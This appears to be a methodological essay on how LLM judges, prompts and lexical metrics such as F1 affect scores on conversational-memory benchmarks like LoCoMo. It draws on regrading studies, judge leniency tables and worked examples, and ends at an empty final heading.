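A small ± shows that the average is repeatable under one setup, but it doesn't show that another team would get a similar score. Chhikara and colleagues, the Mem0 team, scored the memory system Zep at 65.99 ± 0.16 on LoCoMo. The company behind Zep ran its own test and reported 75.14 ± 0.17, blaming errors in how the Mem0 team had set up the system. The company has an interest in the higher number, but whichever score is right, the two are about nine points apart, and each ± is below 0.2.

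A small ± also doesn't mean that the benchmark has enough questions. Ayyagari tested whether each model on Arena-Hard was reliably ahead of the one ranked just below it. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine gaps were too small to be reliable given both rerun noise and the limited number of prompts, and there were still six after removing rerun noise. In Buskila's results, regrading noise would move a model's average score on MedicationQA by about 0.5 points out of 100, but the 95% confidence intervals extend about nine points either side because there are only 50 questions.

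A small ± also doesn't show that the judge is right. A judge that accepted every answer would score each system at 100 ± 0. A judge that accepted each answer with 50% probability would score each system at about 50, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points on 1,540 questions. Errors that a judge repeats in every run don't add to the ±, and they can be common. LoCoMo's judge accepted up to 63% of the intentionally wrong answers in a test by Penfield Labs.

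## How much does the score depend on which judge and which prompt are used?

Replacing one capable judge model with another typically changes judged accuracy by a few points, while rerunning the same judge changes it by a few tenths of a point. In the largest comparison so far, a more detailed prompt lowered the score by about two points on average. Systems with very different scores usually keep their order under a new judge, but systems with similar scores can switch places.

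### Sixty judges and 600 answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 60 judges on 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge combined one of ten models, one of three prompts and one of two levels of reasoning effort. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task. The middle one added instructions and four examples, and the longest had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

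The judges' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Nearly all their errors came from a small number of answers:

| How far the 60 judges agreed | Answers | Who set the correct label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 agreed | 429 | The judges | 0 |
| At least 90% agreed | 124 | The judges' majority | 263 |
| Less than 90% agreed | 47 | People | 1,004 |

The 47 ambiguous answers make up 8% of the set but account for 79% of the errors. On these, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.1% over all 600 answers. Some of that difference is by definition, since an answer counted as ambiguous only if the judges disagreed about it. Still, the choice of judge model matters most on benchmarks with many borderline answers.

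The choice of judge model mattered more than any other design choice. Changing only the prompt changed 2.5% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning effort changed 2.0%, with no clear effect on accuracy.

### How equally accurate judges give different scores

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong answer, which raises the score, or reject a right one, which lowers it. The total effect is:

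judged accuracy − true accuracy = (false acceptances − false rejections) / number of answers

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Two judges each grade 40 answers incorrectly, so both are 96% accurate. The first judge accepts 40 wrong answers, which raises the system's score from 60% to 64%. The second rejects 40 correct answers, which lowers it to 56%. The two scores differ by 8 points, but a validation that reported only accuracy would show no difference between the judges.

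Real judges come close to this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. Combining this with the number of errors gives each model's effect on the score, averaged over the three prompts and two reasoning levels:

| Judge model | Accuracy | Leniency | Effect on score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97.2% | +5.6 |
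| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 86.8% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 78.9% | +2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 77.2% | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 69.4% | +1.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.1% | 62.9% | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 58.6% | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 43.2% | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 44.2% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41.1% | −0.8 |

Nine of the ten judge models give scores within 3.3 points of each other, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gives a score well above the rest. Replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Gemini as the judge would raise the score of the same 600 answers by 6.4 points.

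Two judges in the study also match the invented example almost exactly. Gemini with the shortest prompt and DeepSeek with the longest each made 76 errors in 1,200 verdicts, so both were 93.7% accurate. But 74 of Gemini's errors were false acceptances, while 54 of DeepSeek's were false rejections, so the scores they gave differ by 8.7 points.

### Limits of the study

The study's main weakness is that most of the labels came from the judges themselves. Each model supplied six of the 60 judges. If all six disagreed with the other 54, the 90% agreement among the judges was enough for the study to count that model as wrong, even if it was right. This probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, because 187 of its 214 errors were on the ambiguous answers, which people had labelled.

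Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, so the study also can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash is lenient towards all models' answers or only towards those from Gemini models.

The questions are also very different from LoCoMo's. They are expert problems, many of them mathematical, and a judge may have to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. Disagreements between LoCoMo judges could be smaller, because they mostly compare short personal facts, or larger, because they often apply a vaguer rule.

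### How much the prompt matters

False acceptances made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt, 73.3% with the middle prompt and 52.4% with the longest. These are shares of the errors rather than of all answers, so the score changed much less than the 29-point drop in false acceptances. The error counts imply that the shortest prompt raised the score by 2.1 points on average and the longest by 0.2, a difference of 1.9 points. The difference was about four points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

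The longest prompt may have made judges stricter because of its instructions rather than its length. Under that prompt, the judge must also check the reasoning behind an answer and fail the whole response for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. Two thirds of the judges had no such instruction, so a judge that followed it and rejected a right answer for faulty reasoning would often have disagreed with the majority, and the study would then have counted the rejection as false.

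Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, partly because extra detail did not improve accuracy. That advice suits someone who needs each verdict to be right, but the case for it is weaker for a benchmark score. The longest prompt produced the most errors (475, against 406 for the shortest), but its average was the closest to the true one because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancelled out. They might not cancel out on a set with more wrong answers, which would offer more chances for false acceptances.

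Some of the verdicts that changed with the prompt would probably have changed on a rerun anyway. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of rewording from that of rerunning by giving each of 25 judges the same item under two wordings and running each wording twice. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings.

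In one of the four tasks, judges decided whether a statement was factually correct. The rewording could be as slight as changing "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?", with the same YES or NO reply. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points on average. Among judges with reasonably stable verdicts, the drop ranged from about one point for Gemma 4 31B to 14 for Magistral Small. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the average drop was 18.1 points, which is one reason to prefer a right-or-wrong label to a rating.

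The 5.7 points count changed verdicts, so the score would stay the same if as many verdicts moved from YES to NO as from NO to YES. A harmless rewording should change fewer of a LoCoMo judge's verdicts, because that judge is given a reference answer, while the factuality judges had to rely on knowledge from training.

The choice of correctness labels can also change which method looks best at estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Researchers test these methods against labels that can come from a lexical metric or a judge. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the labels that most favoured a particular method often made it look much better. For example, a method based on the least probable token in the answer ranked among the top three in 12.5% of tests when a reference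 set of judges supplied the labels, but in 50% with the most favourable labels.

Anyone who builds a memory system and tries several judges before publishing has the same opportunity. They can remove it by choosing the judge and prompt before seeing any scores.

### Regrading the same LoCoMo answers

LoCoMo papers differ in both the judge and the prompt. *RGMem* (2025) used GPT-4.1, a larger model than the GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judges in other papers. *Synthius-Mem* reports that Hippocampus was scored on a five-point scale and that ENGRAM's judge prompt is unpublished. To measure how much these differences affect the score, researchers need to have several judges grade the same set of answers.

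*Harness the Memory* (2026) did this with 595 answers from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a third benchmark, half of which the original GPT-4o-mini judge had accepted. Four OpenAI models graded them again:

| Judge | Agreement with the original verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, run again | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 91.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.6% |

When the original judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the same answers again, its verdict changed on 4.2% of them. GPT-5-nano disagreed with the original verdict on 16.4%. Because the sample was balanced between accepted and rejected answers, we can't tell from these rates how much a system's score would have changed, and the paper did not recompute any rankings. Agreeing with GPT-4o-mini also doesn't make a judge right, so GPT-5-nano could have been the most accurate of the four judges.

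The judges agreed less on LoCoMo than on LongMemEval. A version of kappa for more than two graders was 0.68 on LoCoMo and 0.89 on LongMemEval. The two benchmarks differ in their questions and also in their grading rules, which are more specific in LongMemEval's prompts than in the Mem0 prompt used for LoCoMo. Uddin and colleagues also report high agreement with specific rules. On Memora's yes-or-no criteria, every pair of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a kappa above 0.80.

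Two other papers report how the scores themselves moved. *User as Code* (2026), which presents a memory system that stores facts about a user as program code, had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade 7,700 LoCoMo and LongMemEval answers that a Gemini model had already graded. The scores fell by two to six points on LoCoMo and by less than two on LongMemEval, and the ranking held. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), an extension of LoCoMo, scored six answering models with two judges:

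| Answering model | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series, 3B | 42.20 | 45.24 | +3.04 |
| First series, 7B | 45.31 | 48.64 | +3.33 |
| First series, 14B | 63.45 | 62.77 | −0.68 |
| Second series, 4B | 54.91 | 56.94 | +2.03 |
| Second series, 8B | 56.89 | 58.54 | +1.65 |
| Second series, 14B | 59.65 | 60.37 | +0.72 |

Both judges ranked the six models in the same order. But the gap between their scores varied by four points across models, so adding a constant to one judge's scores does not give the other's. The best model led the second best by 3.8 points with one judge and 2.4 with the other.

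In *LazyMem* (2026), the judge's errors changed the order of some systems. *LazyMem* used released judge prompts, changed only the model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had three people check every verdict. On LoCoMo, the judge made 294 errors in 3,768 verdicts, and 293 of them were false rejections. It rejected some answers for small differences in form, like "3 weddings" where the reference was "3", and others for adding a cautious remark such as "no exact date is given". On LongMemEval, it made 18 false rejections and 16 false acceptances.

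Every LoCoMo score in the paper was therefore too low, but not by the same amount. Correcting the verdicts raised the scores by between 4 and 11 points:

| System | Judge's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoMemory | 68 | 72 |
| Plain search, top 50 messages | 66 | 74 |
| LightMem | 47 | 58 |

NanoMemory was two points ahead of plain search in the judge's scores, but two points behind after the correction. The people who checked the verdicts could see what the judge had decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the judge could have made more errors than they found.

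These false rejections contrast with the Penfield Labs test, where a LoCoMo judge was far too lenient. *MemLens* (2026), a memory benchmark that includes images, also found a lenient judge. A program checked the judge's verdicts on questions whose answers have a fixed form. Measured against the program, the judge accepted a wrong answer on 5.4% of items and rejected a right one on 1.0%, which raised the average score by about 4.4 points. Three systems that wrote long justifications dropped out of the top ten when the program did the scoring.

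The company that makes a judge is a poor guide to how strict the judge will be. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026), four judges scored three methods on 100 LoCoMo questions. All four ranked the same method first, but DeepSeek-v3.2 was the most lenient and Claude Haiku 4.5 the strictest. The later DeepSeek model in *LazyMem* was very strict, but the prompts and answers also differed, so the version alone may not explain the contrast.

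### Do judges favour related models?

A judge might give higher scores to answers from its own model family, perhaps because their style is familiar or because related models share the same misconceptions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest this may be why Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient towards Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The drop in scores in *User as Code* when Claude replaced a Gemini judge also fits this explanation, since Gemini had written the answers. But both results are equally consistent with the Gemini judge being lenient towards all answers.

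To tell these apart, researchers need answers from several model families, labels from people who don't know which model wrote each answer, and other judges for comparison. Suppose a Gemini judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers from Gemini models and 12% of those from other models. The eight-point difference could arise because Gemini's wrong answers are more convincing. If unrelated judges accept 15% and 10% of the same answers, respectively, five of the eight points aren't explained by the judge's family, and the remaining three are evidence that the Gemini judge favours Gemini models.

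*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison, using human preferences and control judges. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model. The effect was clearest in ratings of overall quality and of how natural a response sounded, which depend more on taste than comparison with a reference answer does.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful tendency for judges to favour their own company's models on short factual answers. It used one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted how often a judge accepted an answer that the other two rejected. The judges did this about as often for their own company's models as for others. The prompt allowed only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, which left little room for favouritism. Mem0's prompt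 leaves much more to the judge's discretion, so this result may not apply to it.

On LoCoMo, there is a real possibility that judges favour answers from their own model family, because OpenAI models are common there. *Harness the Memory* counted 52 memory systems and found that 42 mainly used GPT models, the same family as many of the judges. This may do little harm within a table where every system uses the same answering model, since favouring should raise all the scores by similar amounts. It is a bigger concern when a paper uses a GPT judge to compare a GPT model's answers with those of a Claude or Gemini model.

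As a precaution, an evaluation can bar judges from grading related models. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) did this, which left its Gemini judge with 199 of the 302 answers and its Grok judge with 204. But each system may then be graded by a different set of judges, so its score can rise or fall depending on which judge was excluded.

### What a panel of judges can fix

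A panel is a group of judges that grade the same answers, usually by majority vote. If three judges each make errors on 10% of answers, independently of each other, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Averaging across judges helps in a similar way. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using four judges instead of one roughly halved the spread of their results, as would be expected if the differences between judges were independent.

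Judges' errors are not independent, so a majority vote removes fewer of them than it would if they were. Suppose three judges all grade the same 6% of answers wrongly, and each independently misgrades 4% of the rest. Each judge is then wrong on about 9.8% of answers. A majority vote reduces this only to 6.4%, because it removes most of the individual errors but none of the shared ones. If all the errors were independent, the vote would reduce the error rate to 2.7%. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

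Judges share some errors because they were trained similarly, and others because they all receive the same materials. If the reference answer is wrong, every judge that follows it will make the same mistake. If the prompt has judges accept any answer on the same topic, using three judges instead of one will make them apply that bad rule more consistently.

A majority vote also keeps any bias that most of the judges share. On the 47 ambiguous answers in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, at least 60% of the errors were false acceptances for all ten models, so a panel drawn from them would probably still be too generous on those answers. The study tested panels on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, not on right-or-wrong grading. Averaging three different models reduced the bias in those ratings by 35% to 37%, and adding more models helped little.

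Panels of judges don't always beat a good single judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, the vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 on the paper's measure of agreement with people, while the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4 alone. The other four scored between 44.3 and 46.8, so researchers who don't know in advance which judge is best may reasonably prefer the panel, though it takes several times as many model calls.

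People who want to check a panel's grading can start with the answers on which the judges disagree. Lelièvre and colleagues found few of these, as all three of their judges agreed on 97.0% of short answers about Kiswahili and 92.1% of those about English. The judges' written explanations also helped the team find valid answers missing from the answer key. Checking only the disagreements won't find errors on which all the judges agree.

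### Fixing the prompt and the model version

When a judge prompt is published, other researchers can apply the same rule and see how generous it is. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) prints its full LoCoMo prompt, with wording taken from Mem0 and another system, and states how it combines three judgments per answer. This removes one source of variation between papers, but the regrading studies found that the same prompt can still produce different scores with different judge models.

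Pinning the judge to a dated version keeps the judge the same until the provider retires that version. After that, the old scores are still a valid record of what the judge decided, but nobody can score a new system with the same judge and add it to the table.

If a replacement judge scores only the new systems, comparisons with older systems will reflect differences between the judges as well as between the systems. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a benchmark of spoken descriptions for videos, warns about this in its own switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Some of the apparent improvement in the descriptions came from the change of judge.

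When a judge model is retired, researchers can still compare old systems with new ones by regrading the old systems' answers with the new judge. This takes little work if someone saved the answers. On LoCoMo, the new judge only has to grade 1,540 answers per system, and the memory systems don't have to run again. If only the scores were saved, researchers have to rerun the old systems, and the new answers may differ from the originals. Publishing every answer with its verdict therefore protects against a judge's retirement better than reporting the judge's dated version name.

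Judges with downloadable weights avoid the problem and can be just as accurate. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss 120b made the fewest errors of the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, and it also did best on the 47 answers that people had labelled.

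## What does it mean when the judge and the lexical metrics disagree?

When a judge and F1 disagree about a single answer, either F1 has mis-scored it because of its wording or the judge has made a mistake, and reading the answer usually shows which. When they disagree about a whole system, the first thing to check is how long its answers are. Disagreements about how systems rank are smaller than some papers suggest. In one comparison that emphasizes the disagreement, only systems next to each other in the ranking swapped places. BLEU-1 nearly always rises and falls with F1, so in practice the disagreement is between F1 and the judge.

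### Four combinations for a single answer

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **High F1** | Probably right. Check the answer key, and any date or number that doesn't match exactly. | One decisive word is wrong, or the judge is too strict. Check the words that don't match. |
| **Low F1** | A paraphrase, a long answer, or a judge that is too lenient. Check whether the answer contains the fact. | Probably wrong. Check the answer against the conversation. |

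For short references, 0.5 is a reasonable starting threshold between high and low F1, though no natural line exists. An answer that contains the whole reference scores at least 0.5 unless it is more than three times as long as the reference.

If the judge accepts an answer and its F1 is high, the answer is usually right. But both scores rely on the same reference, so a mistake in the reference makes both scores wrong. A loose grading rule can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge prompt, adapted from the memory system SimpleMem, that allows dates to be one or two days off. Under that rule, the judge should accept "8 May 2023" when the reference is "7 May 2023", and the answer's F1 is 0.67. A program can list the accepted answers whose dates or numbers differ from the reference, and the list is usually short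 enough to read.

If the judge rejects an answer and its F1 is low, the answer is usually wrong or a refusal. The exceptions are right answers that both metrics scored badly. In the Pluto example from Wu and colleagues, the system answered "The user categorizes Pluto as a planet", which had an F1 of only 0.33, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the judge's mistake. An answer like "the day before they talked" can also be right while sharing no words with "7 May 2023", and a judge that isn't given the date of the talk can't confirm it. Someone has to check such answers against the conversation, because comparing them with the reference again won't help. Setting the refusals aside first saves time, since they are easy to find and point to a different problem, where the system found nothing instead of the wrong thing.

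The third combination, where the judge accepts an answer with a low F1, has three common explanations:

| Reference | Answer | Right? | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2023 | Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023 | Yes | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 14:00 | 2 PM | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 March, 2023 | Gina opened her online clothing store on 2023-03-16 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 55-inch | I don't have the specific size of your new Samsung TV | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |

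The scores use SQuAD's normalisation. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the Gina example in *RecMem* as a reason to prefer a judge. The television example comes from He and colleagues, whose judge, Claude 3 Haiku, gave this refusal 4 out of 5 and two other refusals 3 and 2. It also gave 2 to "approximately 33 days" when the reference was "24 days", so the television refusal scored twice as high as a wrong attempt.

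F1 alone can't separate the right answers in this table from the refusal, but recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, can help. The long answer about Caroline has a recall of 1, so its F1 is low only because of the extra words. Accepted answers with a recall near 0 are either paraphrases or mistakes by the judge, so those are worth reading. A search for phrases like "I don't have" or "cannot be determined" will find many of the accepted refusals without anyone having to read through the answers.

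When the judge rejects an answer with a high F1, the quickest check is to print the words that the answer and the reference don't share. Jiang and colleagues give the examples of "Sarah completed the project" for the reference "John completed the project" (F1 0.75) and "not compatible with Mac" for "compatible with Mac" (F1 0.86). The judge is right to reject both because the unmatched words change the meaning. In the "3 weddings" example from *LazyMem* (F1 0.67), the judge is wrong because the only unmatched word is harmless. In general, an unmatched name, number, date or "not" suggests that the judge is right, while an unmatched unit or cautious remark suggests that it is too strict.

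### How length moves a whole system's F1

Dividing a system's average F1 by its judged accuracy gives an upper limit on the average F1 of the answers the judge accepted, because the system's average also includes any F1 from rejected answers. If a system has an average F1 of 20% and a judged accuracy of 60%, its accepted answers had an average F1 of at most about 33%. Those answers must have been long, worded differently from the references, or partly wrong.

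*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* has the clearest evidence on the effect of answer length. The same model got F1 scores of 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9 with three different answering prompts. The paper reports no judged accuracy for these runs, so some prompts may also have produced more right answers.

A rough calculation shows that wordiness alone could explain the differences in F1. Suppose that 70% of the answers were right with every prompt and that wrong answers scored 0. The right answers would then have average F1 scores of 0.27, 0.52 and 0.76. An answer that contains the whole reference gets these scores when it is about 6.5, 2.9 and 1.6 times as long as the reference. For a three-word reference, that is roughly 20, 9 and 5 words, all ordinary lengths for a chatbot's answer. Running a judge on the same three sets of answers would have shown whether accuracy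 differed too.

Researchers know about this effect and often write their prompts to account for it. Dai and colleagues note that many LoCoMo evaluations limit answers to fewer than about five words to raise word overlap, and they keep such limits on LoCoMo so that their scores stay comparable with earlier ones. The limits make F1 more useful, but a strict limit can cut off part of a list that the question asked for.

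Giving every system the same instructions doesn't make their answers equally long. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) told five models to answer 11,528 Reddit questions in fewer than 50 words each. The average length ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words across models. BERTScore precision, a metric that compares words by meaning instead of spelling, seemed to separate the models, with the largest gap between two of them at 0.63 standard deviations. After the team removed the part of the scores that length could predict, the largest gap was 0.09.

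These were opinion questions with no single right answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to LoCoMo. Correcting for length statistically can also remove a real difference between systems if the better one writes longer or shorter answers. However, three judge models also separated the five systems only weakly, which supports the view that the original gap was mostly due to length.

The shortening that Wu and colleagues applied to all answers is a more direct correction. The table shows its effect on six systems, next to their judged accuracy:

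| System | F1 before | F1 after | BLEU-1 before | BLEU-1 after | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 77.8 |
| MemTree | 35.4 | 38.5 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 72.9 |
| MemoryOS | 35.7 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 64.4 |
| LightMem | 29.9 | 34.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 66.6 |
| Mem0 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 25.3 | 28.8 | 62.9 |
| A-Mem | 26.9 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 52.2 |

F1 rose by 0.7 to 7.0 points and BLEU-1 by 0.6 to 6.2, depending on the system. Shortening also brought the F1 ranking closer to the judge's. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.71 to 0.94, because MemTree overtook MemoryOS on F1 and LightMem overtook Mem0. (MemTree's printed judged accuracy doesn't match the average of its four category scores, 67.3, but the order is the same with either figure.) Six systems provide only modest evidence, but this is what we'd expect if wordiness caused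 part of the original disagreement.

Most of the gap between F1 and judged accuracy remains after the answers are shortened. Even without the extra words, Zep's accepted answers had an average F1 of at most 0.55. The remaining gap must come from synonyms, date formats, facts missing from the answer, or wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the averages don't show how much each contributes.

### LangMem and A-Mem on questions about time

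Chhikara and colleagues' results for LoCoMo's 321 temporal questions contain an unusual disagreement. LangMem is an open-source memory tool from the company LangChain, and the A-Mem row comes from the Mem0 team's rerun of A-Mem.

| System | F1 | BLEU-1 | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 with graph memory | 51.55 | 40.28 | 58.13 |
| Mem0 | 48.93 | 40.51 | 55.51 |
| Zep | 42.00 | 34.53 | 49.31 |
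| A-Mem (rerun) | 35.40 | 31.08 | 49.91 |
| LangMem | 30.75 | 25.84 | 23.43 |
| ChatGPT's memory | 14.04 | 11.25 | 21.71 |

LangMem is less than five points behind A-Mem on F1 but more than 26 points behind on judged accuracy. The paper gives both scores for six systems in four categories, and this LangMem result is the only one of the 24 where judged accuracy is lower than F1.

LangMem's judged score is probably not a misprint, because its four category scores average to 58.1, which matches its overall score. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The ratio of BLEU-1 to F1, which depends on length, is 0.84 for LangMem and 0.88 for A-Mem, so their answers were probably about equally long relative to the references. On the 841 single-fact questions, the judge gave LangMem 71 and A-Mem 54, so it didn't score LangMem harshly in general.

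Partial credit for wrong dates is a more likely explanation. When the reference is "7 May 2023", the wrong date "8 May 2023" gets an F1 of 0.67. The vaguer answers "May 2023" and "2023" score 0.80 and 0.50, and even "June 2023", which has the wrong month, scores 0.40. A memory system could easily answer "8 May 2023" by storing the date of the conversation instead of the date of the event.

The scores are consistent with many errors of this kind. Even if every answer the judge accepted had a perfect F1, those answers would contribute only 23.4 of LangMem's 30.75 F1 points, so at least 7.3 must come from rejected answers. If the accepted answers had a more realistic average F1 of 0.7, the rejected ones would contribute about 14 points. That would happen if 69 of the 246 rejected answers were dates with one wrong word and the rest scored 0. With the same 0.7 average, A-Mem's rejected answers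 would contribute less than one point. LangMem may have guessed a date where A-Mem declined to answer or said something unrelated.

This is only a hypothesis, and confirming it would require reading LangMem's answers. If they were mostly right but the judge misread their form, then the judge was too strict. The F1 and judged scores could also come from different runs. Chhikara and colleagues blame missing timestamps for the low score of ChatGPT's memory, but they don't discuss LangMem's score.

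Anyone with the answers could start with a simple test that Krishnappa and colleagues used on their metrics. They paired each answer with a different question and scored it again. The mismatched answers still averaged a BLEU-1 of 16.6, compared with 21.1 to 22.6 for the correctly matched ones. The mismatched score is unusually high because they compared each answer with a median of 14 human replies and kept the best score. On LoCoMo, shuffling LangMem's answers among the temporal questions would show how much F1 a system gets just for naming some date in the right year.

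A-Mem's score in this comparison is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues also ran A-Mem and Mem0 on LoCoMo, using GPT-4o-mini and the judge prompt from the Mem0 paper. On temporal questions A-Mem scored 62.0 and Mem0 52.0, the reverse of the Mem0 team's ranking. Wu and colleagues used other models and found Mem0 ahead, 61.7 to 52.0. How a team sets up the software can evidently change a temporal score by ten points or more. Both of these A-Mem scores are still far above LangMem's 23.4.

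### Do F1 and the judge rank systems differently?

Jiang and colleagues tested this with six memory systems on LoCoMo. GPT-4o-mini judged every system under three prompts, taken from the papers on MAGMA, Nemori and SimpleMem, which were also three of the systems in the test. All the scores here are on a 100-point scale:

| System | F1 | MAGMA's prompt | Nemori's prompt | SimpleMem's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
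| Nemori | 50.2 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 64.9 |
| MAGMA | 46.7 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| MemoryOS | 41.3 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| SimpleMem | 26.8 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 28.9 |
| A-Mem | 11.6 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 48.2 |
| MemSkill | 8.2 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 12.7 |

F1 and the judge rank the systems in nearly the same order, so the rankings don't support the sharp contrast the paper draws between them. The paper describes "a significant disconnect" between F1 and the judge, and calls the judge's ranking robust because it hardly changes with the prompt. The Spearman correlation between F1 and the judge is 0.89 with MAGMA's prompt, 0.94 with Nemori's and 0.89 with SimpleMem's. Between F1's ranking and the judge's, SimpleMem and A-Mem swap places under all three prompts, Nemori and MAGMA swap under two, and the other systems keep their places. The rankings from MAGMA's and Nemori's prompts also differ by one swap, so F1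 agrees with Nemori's prompt exactly as well as MAGMA's prompt does.

The prompt had a large effect on the scores. Nemori's scores ranged from 60.2 to 78.1, while MAGMA's ranged from 66.5 to 74.1. Part of the reason is that MAGMA's prompt gives partial credit, such as 0.6 for a partly correct answer, whereas Nemori's prompt has only two labels and includes an instruction to be generous.

MAGMA and Nemori each came first under their own prompt, but SimpleMem stayed fifth under its own. MAGMA also came first under SimpleMem's prompt. Three of the paper's authors, including the first author, also co-wrote MAGMA. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the authors had an interest in which metric readers trust, because the choice between F1 and a judge decides whether MAGMA or Nemori wins under two of the three prompts.

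One real disagreement remains, and rank correlations hide its size. SimpleMem is 15 points ahead of A-Mem on F1 and about 20 points behind with the judge. Jiang and colleagues explain this by the way the systems work. In their view, A-Mem gives coherent answers that don't repeat the original words, while SimpleMem's F1 reflects surface-level memorisation. If so, A-Mem should have a very low F1 wherever researchers test it, but it doesn't:

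| Test of A-Mem on LoCoMo | Answering model | F1 | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 48.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, before shortening | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 11.6 | 48.0 to 51.2 |

The F1 in the first row is the average of the four category scores, weighted by the number of questions. Judged accuracy is about the same in all three tests, but F1 in the third is less than half that in the others. Differences in the wording of the answers would explain this better than anything about A-Mem's memory. With Nemori's prompt, A-Mem's accepted answers had an average F1 of at most 0.23, the score of an answer that contains the whole reference and is nearly eight times as long. For SimpleMem, the limit is 0.90, which allows answers almost identical to the references. The tests may also differ in their questions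 or in how they normalise the text, so answer lengths would be needed to confirm that wording explains the gap.

Six systems are also easy to rank when their judged scores range from about 20 to almost 80. The twelve systems that Wu and colleagues compared are a harder test because many of their scores are close. The correlation between F1 and the judged score was 0.95 with the smaller answering model and 0.75 with the larger one, or 0.82 if MemTree's overall judged score is recalculated from its categories. After that correction, the main disagreements are over MemGAS, which ranks fourth on F1 and ninth with the judge, and LightMem, which ranks ninth on F1 and fourth with the judge.

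| Type of question | MemGAS, F1 | LightMem, F1 | MemGAS, judge | LightMem, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts (841) | 52.0 | 40.7 | 76.1 | 72.1 |
| Combining several facts (282) | 41.0 | 27.6 | 82.6 | 67.0 |
| Time and dates (321) | 25.5 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 80.1 |
| Open-domain (96) | 21.2 | 22.2 | 49.0 | 56.3 |
| **Overall** | 42.5 | 39.7 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

F1 and judged accuracy have the same winner in all four categories but different winners overall. MemGAS leads on single facts by 11 points of F1 but only four points of judged accuracy, while LightMem leads on dates by 27 points of F1 and 40 points of judged accuracy. Both metrics show that MemGAS is better at retrieving facts and LightMem is much better with dates, so there is little need to choose which metric to believe. The overall winner depends on how much weight each skill gets.

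On LoCoMo, the judge's overall ratings and the overall F1 scores put the four models tested by He et al. in nearly opposite orders, although the paper reports no systematic difference between the two rankings. The model trained on questions from both benchmarks has the highest F1 (13.1) and the lowest judge rating (3.22 out of 5). The one trained only on LongMemEval has the highest rating (3.30) and the second-lowest F1 (12.0).

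However, the paper's F1 scores by question type are inconsistent with its overall F1 scores. Averaging them, weighted by the number of questions, would rank the model trained on both benchmarks last, as the judge does. In any case, the four models' scores are too close to show whether the two metrics agree.

### How to find the cause

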